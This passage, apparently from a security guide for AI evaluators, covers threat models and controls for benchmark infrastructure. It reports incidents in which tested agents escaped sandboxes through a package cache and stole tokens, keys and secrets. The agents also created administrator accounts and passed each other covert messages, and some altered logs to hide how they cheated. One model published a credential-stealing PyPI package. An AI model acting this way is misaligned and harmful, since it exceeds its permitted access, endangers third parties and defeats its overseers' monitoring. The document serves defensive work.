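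Harbor also follows the address in the reply. Distribution's developers treated this behaviour as a flaw and fixed it, but Harbor's developers document it as normal because some registries, including Docker Hub, issue tokens from a different server. They leave operators to decide which registries to trust, and advise them to connect Harbor only to those.

Jobs can also share a login to the cache. OpenAI gave many of its research jobs the same Artifactory account, which could write files as well as download packages. In May 2026, an agent whose task needed a missing file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the notes and added their own, using the cache as a message board. The account's write access let them do this without exploiting a flaw.

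A shared account makes such behaviour harder to deal with because the account name doesn't show which job wrote a file, and an operator can't block one job without blocking the others.

Messages between agents can also ruin a measurement. If agents share hints across twenty attempts at a task, the attempts are no longer independent, and the success rate doesn't show what one agent can do alone. OpenAI's agents mostly discussed tasks they couldn't solve. ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks mentioned on the board.

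### OpenAI's test environment before July 2026

OpenAI ran its training and evaluation jobs in a service that gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command line and Python. Engineers controlled each job's network access separately from its container. Some jobs were meant to have no internet access. Others could read web pages through a central service called WebCache, or install packages through internal servers that included Artifactory. OpenAI calls these servers package mirrors, but Artifactory fetched files on request, which makes it a pull-through cache.

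OpenAI used the internal servers to reduce direct contact with the outside and to make package installation more reliable. It also wanted to keep jobs from contacting forbidden sites and to record their network activity. The design would have met these sensible aims for jobs that used the cache normally, but it gave much less protection against a job that attacked the cache.

That was a serious gap for a hacking test such as ExploitGym. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Agents being tested exploited previously unknown flaws in the cache and reached the internet.

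The first attempts came during ordinary training, not a hacking test. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet with material from Google Drive that it couldn't open, so it tried to reach the material through Artifactory and failed. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but it is hard to make sure that every one of so many training tasks can be solved as intended. A team that plans to isolate only its hacking tests should therefore consider what a persistent agent might do when an ordinary task has a broken link.

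OpenAI also had several warnings before the agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. More followed:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of its research network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | Artifactory had stopped working, and someone had administrator-level control of it | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
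| 6 July | | Brought a rebuilt server into use without the shared account, and reported a flaw to JFrog |
| 7 July | | Resumed its hacking tests |

By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt cache and found a new way to leave each other messages. The incident response staff did not yet understand what the message board was for.

JFrog argues that repair speed is now the most important factor in security, and says OpenAI was running a fully corrected system less than two days after "the first security event". It is unclear which event JFrog means, since OpenAI dates the first forbidden connection through Artifactory to 26 May. Fast repairs help against reported flaws, but they could not have stopped the agents on 8 July, which used a flaw that neither company knew about. OpenAI had blocked the route it had found, but the agents could still send requests to a program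 with internet access, so they needed only one more unknown flaw to reach the internet.

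## Drawing the threat model for an evaluation

OpenAI relied on its package cache to keep test jobs off the internet, and the design failed when agents attacked the cache itself. A threat model is a written statement of what a team is protecting, from whom, which routes an attacker could take, and what the team trusts. Writing one can reveal a dependence like OpenAI's before a test starts. The invented example, with eight hosts, 500 task images and a shared cache, is small enough to work through in full.

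### What the team has to protect

- Credentials: the access keys on the hosts, the login stored in the cache, and any tokens for the hub.
- Model weights: anyone can download the weights in the example, so nobody gains by stealing them. If a developer lent the team an unreleased model, its weights would probably be the most valuable thing on the hosts.
- Valid scores: the team runs the benchmark to get a number that other people can rely on.
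- Other people's systems: the hub, the registries, and the machines of strangers who have nothing to do with the test.

It is easy to leave scores out of a threat model because an attacker can ruin them without stealing anything. A stranger who changes a task image can make wrong answers pass, and the model being tested can cheat. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to hide how they had got an answer by altering their logs or planting code in the container that evaluated them.

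### Who may act

A hostile publisher controls everything in an upload but has no access to the team's network, so the attack depends on the team choosing that upload. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* notes that the poisoned model can be new or an altered copy of an existing one.

Someone who steals a publisher's account doesn't have to persuade a team to adopt a package or model that the team already uses. Checking the publisher's reputation doesn't help against this attack, and it helps little against a publisher who attracts users with something harmless and later sends them a malicious update. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* points out that teams often look hardest at a component when they first consider it, so a later update may get less scrutiny.

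The team itself starts the tested model inside the sandbox, gives it a command line, and may let it attempt each task many times. The model can do damage without being hostile. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

A model's good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how it will behave in a test, because evaluators often deliberately leave its usual safeguards out of hacking tests. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while taking ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

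### What the team trusts

A threat model is more useful when each assumption is a statement that someone can check. "The sandbox is isolated" is too vague to check. "The sandbox can contact only the cache" is better, because an engineer can test it by trying to contact something else from inside the sandbox. "The cache contacts only PyPI and the container registry" is harder to check, because it has to hold even when a client sends requests designed to make the cache contact other hosts.

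Some assumptions are about people. A team with 150 host packages trusts perhaps 150 maintainers to be honest and to keep control of their accounts. Nobody can check that directly, so the team should ask what happens if one maintainer is dishonest or loses control of an account.

### Downloads that act against the evaluator

| Artifact | Where its code runs | What the code can reach | What would have to fail |
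|---|---|---|---|
| Task image | Sandbox | The task's files, the tests that grade the answer, the cache | The tag no longer leads to a genuine image. To reach the host, the code must also get past the container or exploit the engine |
| Host package | Host | Access keys, results, the model's files | One maintainer turns hostile or loses an account |
| Package the model installs | Sandbox | The same as a task image | The model picks a malicious package. To reach the host, the code must also escape |
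| Model | Host, during loading | The same as a host package | The publisher is hostile, and the loading library runs code from the repository |
| Dataset | Host, during loading | The same as a host package | The publisher is hostile, and the loading library treats part of the data as instructions |

The last column shows how many things must go wrong before a stranger gets the access keys. The number is one for a host package and at least two for the other four rows, so the host packages deserve attention first, even though the 500 images outnumber them.

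Counting failures this way can understate the risk if one of them has already happened. On a host with an old version of runc or the NVIDIA toolkit, the isolation around a task image may already be broken, so an attack would need only a malicious image. An old version of a loading library creates the same problem for models and datasets.

Whether image tags can be trusted depends on who can write to the registry. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries exposed to the internet, 70 percent of which allowed write access. The count covers only exposed registries, so it doesn't show that most public images are at risk, but it is a reason to ask where a small research group keeps its benchmark images before trusting their tags.

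### The tested model against the cache or the hub

In the threat model, it is safer to treat the cache as something the tested model controls than as just a service the sandbox uses. The team can then ask what else the model could reach from the cache.

At OpenAI, on 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape an Artifactory container, took over the host machine, and moved on to connected systems. Early the next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

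In a separate run on 19 July, agents based on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in parts of the cache readable without logging in, and used them to become administrators again. A threat model that treats each run as a new attacker starting from nothing would not cover this.

OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time. It warns that agents can combine weaknesses that look harmless when a team assesses them separately. A shared account, a cache that accepts files and an overdue Linux update might each seem minor, and a team doing an ordinary review could easily put off fixing all three.

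In the invented example, the team could ask whether anything the model writes during task 17 is still readable during task 18. If it is, the 500 tasks are not independent attempts, for either security or scoring.

The hub needs its own line in the threat model. A model that can reach Hugging Face may be able to upload to it even if nobody gave the model an account. OpenAI's agents had no account of their own and used tokens that other people had left exposed.

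### When strangers run what the model publishes

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. On 30 July 2026, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations. One case involved a package on PyPI.

Claude Mythos 5 was taking a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the participant has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the exercise. The model published a malicious package on the real PyPI in an attempt to get the exercise's fictional company to install it.

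PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

In a longer analysis in September, Anthropic said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that were deliberately installing new packages in isolated environments. This makes the incident less harmful than if the package had infected 15 ordinary users. It also shows that such a package can steal credentials even from a company whose business is to run suspicious code.

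To the security company, this was the same as any other hostile download, even though the publisher was a model taking a test. An evaluator therefore has to protect people who use the same registries but never agreed to take part in the test and can't know it exists.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had gone ahead believing that everything they encountered was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September and now thinks the model was reckless and interpreted the evidence in a biased way. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that a system was real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

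The newer explanation matters for the threat model because a model that is merely misinformed could be stopped by better instructions. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the run with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task:

| Position of the reminder | Share of replays in which the model stopped at once |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
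| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Instructions help, but their effect faded within three turns, and the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A team shouldn't count telling the model not to do something as a safeguard for third parties.

This risk also exists when the network is configured as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the same model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose.

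In the invented example, the sandbox can reach only the cache, so the model could publish a package only by misusing the cache or finding a connection that nobody knew about. Anthropic and its partner had such a connection and learned of it only during the review, months after the earliest incident.

### Are malicious uploads too rare to matter?

Even if few uploads are malicious, the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of downloads. Let *p* be the share of uploads that are malicious and *n* the number of downloads. If a team picks uploads independently and at random, the chance that one download is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of getting at least one malicious upload is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

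The two counts of malicious models on Hugging Face from earlier sections give very different answers:

| Models downloaded | At 41 in 105,000 | At 5 in 3.27 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.00015% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 0.15% |

Both rates support the objection for a team that loads one model. For a company that tests a thousand models, the higher rate gives about a one-in-three chance, while the lower rate still gives almost none. Much of the argument therefore depends on which count is more accurate, and neither was designed to measure this.

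If we guess that the higher rate also applies to images, packages and datasets, the example's 652 artifacts have a 22 percent chance of including a malicious one. But that treats the 500 images as separate choices, when a single group publishes all of them. If the team counts publishers, assuming one for each package, there are 153 choices and the chance falls to about 6 percent. Counting every artifact separately therefore makes the formula overstate the chance of including a malicious one. It also understates how many could be malicious at once, since an attacker who stole one account could compromise all 500 images.

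People also look for well-known names rather than choosing models at random, and attackers know this. Suppose 100,000 uploads include 40 malicious ones, and 20 of those imitate a currently popular model. If 200 uploads carry that model's name, one in ten of them is malicious, compared with one in 2,500 overall. An engineer who picks from the search results for that name faces the one-in-ten rate. Following the link on the developer's own site avoids the imitations, but doesn't protect against theft of the developer's account. The fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, so people could find it without searching.

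The risk also varies over time, and a yearly average describes neither a single install nor frequent automated installs well. PyPI offered the malicious LiteLLM versions for 152 minutes, or about 0.03 percent of a year. A person who installed the newest version once, at a random moment that year, would almost certainly have missed them, while an automated job that installed it every hour would have installed them two or three times.

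A stronger form of the objection is that controls take time the team could spend on research. At the higher of the two rates, an engineer would have to inspect about 2,560 models to find a malicious one, which would take more than a working year at an hour each. Some of the malicious models found would have been harmless to the team anyway, because several of the malicious uploads described earlier worked only on Windows, and servers for AI work mostly run Linux.

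The rarity of malicious uploads by strangers is a good argument against inspecting every download by hand. It is a weaker argument against measures whose effort doesn't grow with the number of downloads, such as keeping access keys off the hosts. It also has no bearing on what the tested model does with its own access.

For the model, the best available figure comes from Anthropic's July review, in which six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. If the example team made 20 attempts at each of its 500 tasks, the same formula would give a 35 percent chance of at least one break-in. That is probably much too high for ordinary coding tasks, because Anthropic's runs were hacking tests and the affected ones had open internet access.

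The risk also varies between tests, which the average doesn't show. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise, so the circumstances of that exercise clearly mattered. When Anthropic later simulated the circumstances of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Still, with a rate of one in 23,500 across all tests, the rate could be very high in the one test with an open connection and no permitted solution.

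### How MITRE classifies these routes

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. The catalogue groups methods of attack, which it calls techniques, under 16 broader goals, or tactics. It also gives each technique a maturity label, and the labels here are "Demonstrated" and the stronger "Realized". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), in version 2026.07, covers most of the ways in which a download can harm an evaluator:

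| Route | Entry in ATLAS | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| A model file runs code on loading | Model | Realized |
| A dataset carries malware | Data | Realized |
| A chat template changes what an agent does | Unsafe AI Artifacts | Realized |
| An installed package runs malicious code | Malicious Package | Realized |
| Someone overwrites an image's name or tag | Container Registry | Demonstrated |

The entries for models, data and registries belong to a wider class, which MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* defines as gaining access through the parts of the supply chain unique to AI, including hardware, data, software and models. MITRE's *Data* covers both poisoned training examples and ordinary malware, which need different defences, so a team whose threat model lists "dataset" should write down which of the two it means.

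MITRE revised the entry for unsafe artifacts in July 2026 to state that an attack need not exploit a flaw, because an artifact can do harm through functions that the software supports on purpose. This fits pickle files and chat templates well. The entry for malicious packages is too narrow, because it describes packages that do harm when a user imports them, whereas LiteLLM's startup file and many npm scripts ran without an import.

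The catalogue is much less useful for a model under test that attacks the systems around it. All 16 tactic descriptions refer to an "adversary" who acts on AI systems. That word could cover a model, but where the descriptions mention AI agents, they present them as valuable targets. Another entry lists generative AI among the tools an adversary may obtain. Neither role fits the agents at OpenAI, which attacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them to.

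The entry on container registries describes an adversary who replaces a trusted image in the victim's registry so that automated jobs download the replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did almost exactly this to the company's cache while taking the company's own test. A team that used the entry to decide whom to keep out would have looked for an outside intruder.

MITRE's related projects have a similar emphasis. The first scenarios in its work on rehearsing attacks against AI systems included one in which hidden instructions mislead an organisation's chatbot (MITRE, 2026). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, gained AI-related techniques in October, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. "AI-assisted" suggests that people carried out the breach using AI as a tool.

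D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, is meant to link attacks to the files, processes and other objects they affect, so that defenders can see where to intervene. It lists several of the ATLAS supply-chain techniques but doesn't yet link them to any objects. For now, a team can take most of its list of hostile downloads from ATLAS, but it will have to work out for itself what its model could do to the cache, the hub and the people who use them.

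## Controls on what comes in and what it can reach

A team can check downloads before using them and limit what a program can reach in case a check misses something. In the invented example, both are easier if the team replaces its shared pull-through cache with a mirror that it fills before the test.

### An import procedure for the example

| Step | What the team does | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Names the 500 images, 150 packages, model and dataset, with exact versions | The team's own code repository |
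| 2. Fetch | Downloads what is on the list and nothing else | An import machine with internet access and no secrets |
| 3. Check | Compares hashes and signatures, scans files, reads code and settings | The import machine |
| 4. Convert | Turns a pickle model into safetensors, or a scripted dataset into Parquet | A disposable virtual machine without internet access |
| 5. Record | Writes down the digest of every final file | The code repository |
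| 6. Copy | Loads the files into the mirror | The mirror, which everyone else can only read |
| 7. Run | Installs, loads and pulls from the mirror alone | The eight hosts and their sandboxes |

The first list will probably be incomplete, because benchmarks often download things their instructions don't mention, such as a small model that grades answers. A trial run on a machine that logs outbound requests will reveal most of these. The exact version of the model or dataset is a commit hash, and the exact version of an image is the digest its tag points to. Engineers should copy the names from the developer's or benchmark's own site.

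The import machine will eventually handle hostile files, so it should have no connection to the hosts and hold no access keys, except that a model requiring a login needs a token that can read only that model. The machine should accept Python packages only as wheels, so that pip doesn't run their build programs. It can copy images as compressed layers without unpacking them, which avoids flaws in the unpacking software at this stage.

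Five hundred images are too many to read by hand, but a short program can read their configurations, which are small text files separate from the layers. It can flag the few images with an odd working directory, an ONBUILD instruction or an environment variable that changes which code a program loads. A person has to read the model's chat template and any Python files.

The team can require package versions to be at least a week old. PyPI (2025) reports that it handled 66 percent of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92 percent within a day, and that the slowest took four days. Those times start when someone reports the package, not when the attacker uploads it, so a seven-day wait covers the slowest removal only if the report arrives within three days of the upload.

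Conversion needs its own machine because loading a pickle file runs any code inside it. On the import machine, that code could alter the other 651 artifacts before anyone records their digests. Conversion therefore runs in a disposable virtual machine that receives one file and returns one. Malicious code could still write the wrong weights into the new file, so the team should check that the converted model gives sensible answers.

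The digests belong in the code repository, where a change needs a second person's approval. If they were stored on the mirror, someone who took over the mirror could replace a file and its digest together.

Before the real run, an engineer should try to contact PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face from a host and from a sandbox, and every attempt should fail. The mirror also makes monitoring simpler. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that a package installation, a credential lookup and an outbound request each look ordinary on their own. But when the team knows all 652 artifacts in advance, a request for anything else is either a mistake or worth investigating.

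The mirror has to supply updates for the hosts as well. A fix for runc or the NVIDIA toolkit should skip the one-week wait.

### What each check proves

| Check | What it proves | How a malicious file can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | These are the same bytes that someone recorded earlier | The bytes were malicious when that person recorded them |
| Signature | Whoever controlled a certain key or account signed these bytes | The signer is dishonest, or an attacker controls the key or account |
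| Provenance record | A certain build process made the file from a certain source | An attacker has changed the source or the build |
| Scan | The scanner found nothing it recognises as dangerous | The attack is new, or the scanner can't read the file |

A file can pass all four checks and still be harmful. The checks are useful because each one forces the attacker to do something different. A stranger who uploads a look-alike package can give it a valid digest and signature, but can't sign it as the real project.

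Signatures are only useful if people can tell whose they are. PyPI used to accept PGP signatures, which required maintainers to keep a private key for years and users to work out which key belonged to which project. In November 2024, it introduced attestations, which are signed statements about a package file (PyPI, 2024). Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build the system, explains in *Are we PEP 740 yet?* that an attestation can name the exact source repository that produced the package. Willison notes in *PyPI now supports digital attestations* that nothing guaranteed this link before.

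Attestations rely on Sigstore, a free signing service, so maintainers don't have to keep a signing key. When a project's build process is about to publish a file, it proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate valid for a few minutes. It signs the file with a temporary key, then discards the key, and a public log records the event. According to Sigstore, projects that use Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default.

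This default has helped adoption, but most uploads still lack an attestation:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Attestations on PyPI at launch, November 2024 | Over 20,000 |
| Top 360 projects with attestations at launch | Just over 5% |
| Uploads with an attestation, 2025 | 17% |
| Uploads through Trusted Publishing, 2025 | Over 20% |
| Projects using Trusted Publishing, end of 2025 | Over 50,000 |

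PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, so 17 percent is roughly 660,000 files. The industry analyst firm RedMonk found in 2026 that Trusted Publishing, short-lived credentials and provenance were becoming standard across the major package registries. This finding describes what the registries offer, and publishers may be slower to use these features.

If the example's 150 packages matched the 2025 average, only about 26 would have an attestation, so the team can't reject all the others. It can investigate any package that used to have attestations and now lacks one. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that a newer type of Python lock file records attestation information. If an attacker uploaded a release directly to PyPI, as happened to LiteLLM, users of a project that normally publishes attestations would see that one was missing.

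The first Ultralytics attack came through the project's real build process, so attestations could not expose it. But Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations let responders audit the malicious activity during and after the incident.

For models, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a model-signing specification. A model is a folder of files, so the signer lists each file with its hash and signs the list, using Sigstore or an ordinary key. If someone swaps the chat template, verification fails even though the weights are the same. Converting a model changes its files, so the team needs to verify the developer's signature before conversion and rely on its own digest afterwards.

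### Live internet, cache or mirror

| Arrangement | Usability | Freshness | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Everything works | Always current | Every outside system the model can reach |
| Pull-through cache | Nearly every package from the sources it supports | Current, unless it holds back new releases | The cache, and the internet if someone takes the cache over |
| Pre-filled mirror | Only what the team imported | As old as the last import | The mirror's own software, and bad files that passed the checks |

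Old content is often an advantage for a benchmark. A team that uses the same unchanged mirror to test one model in March and another in June knows that a new library version didn't cause the difference in the models' scores.

A mirror can have flaws as serious as a cache's, but it has no internet connection, so a model that takes it over controls one more machine and still can't reach the internet. The model could, however, alter files that the hosts will install later. The hosts should therefore check every file against the recorded digests or use a separate mirror that the sandboxes can't contact.

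OpenAI has since adopted a pre-filled store on a far larger scale. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported in October that the company would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. They now work with saved and indexed web pages, which OpenAI calls an "offline world". According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that neither training nor most testing needs the live internet. This is good evidence that a company with large resources can work this way, and storing what a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks needs should be easier than storing a copy of the web.

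On 20 September, a model got outside the offline world through a mistake in its settings for DNS, the address lookup system that attackers had also used to send stolen data off PyTorch users' machines. A sandbox that uses only a mirror needs just one address, which an engineer can write into its settings, so the team can block outside DNS completely.

In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler argues that physically separating data centres from the internet would require research teams at sites around the world, and he doubts that the benefit would justify this. That measure is stricter than the one proposed here. In the example, engineers can still manage the hosts remotely, although that connection needs its own protection.

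### Packages nobody foresaw

A more practical objection is that a model may have good reason to use a package that nobody imported. Good engineers can solve the same task with different libraries, and a model that can't get the one it would otherwise use may score lower than it should.

The simplest remedy is to give the sandboxes a larger mirror. The hosts need exactly 150 packages, and a malicious package there could read the access keys. The sandboxes contain less to steal, so the team might import several thousand popular packages for them with only automatic checks. A trial run with another model would show which packages are missing from the mirror, although different models may choose different packages.

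If a package is still missing, the mirror can log the request, and the team can decide later whether to import the package and repeat the task. A person should make that decision, because the model may have invented the name and an attacker may have registered it. The team should count tasks affected by missing packages separately from ordinary failures.

Missing packages are a security problem too. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. A team that restricts packages without fixing the tasks that depend on them could therefore encourage the probing it wants to prevent. It may help to tell the model that the mirror is its only source of packages and that it can end a task by naming the package it lacks. But instructions are a weak safeguard, so the other limits have to work even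 when the model ignores them.

A few tests need current software, such as those that measure how well a model chooses between new libraries. The team can run these separately, with a cache that no host uses, and delete the cache afterwards.

### Limiting the damage when a check fails

#### Credentials for one job

Each job should have its own credentials that expire when the job ends. In the example, the sandbox for task 17 could receive a token that lets it read the mirror for two hours. If the mirror holds only public files, this token protects very little, but it lets the team trace and block a single job, which a shared account would not.

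The program that issues tokens must enforce their limits. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained year-long tokens from Artifactory without logging in. Four days later, they stole the key Artifactory used to sign tokens and made their own administrator token. Short lifetimes don't help against someone who can sign new tokens, so the signing key should be on a different machine from the service the sandboxes use.

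Limiting what each credential can read matters as much as limiting how long it lasts. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys. If each credential had been able to read only the few secrets its own service needed, the theft would have exposed far fewer.

#### No shared write access

OpenAI removed the shared Artifactory account after the first break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent then left messages by creating directories on the server without logging in and putting the messages in the directory names. A server may therefore accept writes even when no account has permission to write. It is safer to put the files on a disk that the server can't change, and to have an engineer try to write to it from a sandbox.

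This won't stop every kind of communication. In later tests, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages by changing the contents of a processor's built-in memory cache and measuring how long data took to load. A team that needs fully independent attempts could run the sandboxes for its most sensitive tests on separate physical machines, which don't share a processor.

#### Virtual machines for untrusted code

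Commands written by the tested model should run in virtual machines, preferably with the container engine inside, but a virtual machine alone is not enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a researcher who tested the model GPT 5.6-Cyber and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". The researcher blames the large number of features that an agent can attack, including seemingly harmless ones such as running with a display. Removing features that the test doesn't need is therefore an easy way to improve containment.

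#### Network rules outside the sandbox and the cache

If a sandbox enforces its own network rules, a program that takes over the sandbox can switch them off. The rules should be enforced on separate equipment, such as a firewall that neither the sandbox nor the host can reconfigure. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, has a Kubernetes add-on whose sandboxes have no internet access by default. Task authors must list any domains a sandbox may contact.

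OpenAI's outbound controls partly worked on 9 July. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the controls were enforced outside that machine and blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory, the package cache, which the controls allowed. No equally strict rule limited what the cache itself could reach. On 8 July, the first outside site that agents reached through the rebuilt cache was a public bug tracker, which no package installer needs. A firewall that let Artifactory contact only package registries would have blocked that request, whichever flaw the agents had used.

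Even a short list of permitted sites can allow too much access if one of the sites runs users' programs. On 26 May, agents that could read web pages through OpenAI's WebCache used exposed tokens to set up a small relay program in a Hugging Face Space. Five minutes later, they used it to send a search to Google. Access to the hub now let them contact anything the Space could reach. In the example, only the import machine needs to contact the hub, and no tested model runs on that machine.

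### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI made some changes within days. From 20 July, it required every research job of this kind to run in a small virtual machine and at first blocked all outbound connections. It also cut these jobs off from Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

OpenAI's announcements in August went further but described unfinished work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had "started implementing" stronger requirements and that many jobs for its coming model Astra remained paused until they met them. One requirement, which the old design did not meet, is that a break-in at a single job or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet.

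The technical report of 26 August lists its measures under "Changes made", although it describes several as still in progress. High-risk jobs are not allowed to access the internet, directly or through another service, except for a store of saved web content. Two independent sets of network controls enforce this, and OpenAI is adding safeguards to stop jobs from changing their own network limits. It is also developing tools to halt a whole evaluation quickly.

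Later events tested some of these measures:

| Measure | Status | What tests or events have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory removed from research sandboxes | Done by late August | This route is closed |
| Virtual machines for untrusted code | Required since 20 July | OpenAI's own agents later found ways to escape |
| No live internet during frontier training | In force by October | A model got out on 20 September through the DNS mistake |
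| Wider monitoring of agents | In use and growing | Outside reviewers found flaws in an earlier version |
| Tools to halt evaluations | In development in August | No published test |

After the September escape, OpenAI paused its frontier training and set teams of agents to attack the new defences. It resumed training on 1 October. According to the company, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route could still exist, as could one that the monitors would notice only after the model was outside. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI says it used the results to strengthen its defences. The exercise is better evidence than a list of plans, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and chose what to publish.

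Outside reviewers have mostly not examined these controls. Researchers from two non-profit organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July incident, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, which checked the main findings of OpenAI's investigation and helped identify improvements but did not thereby test the finished defences.

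METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system in a separate review between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the system. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their summary in October. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, before most of the changes, and neither of their reviews tested the new sandboxes or network rules.
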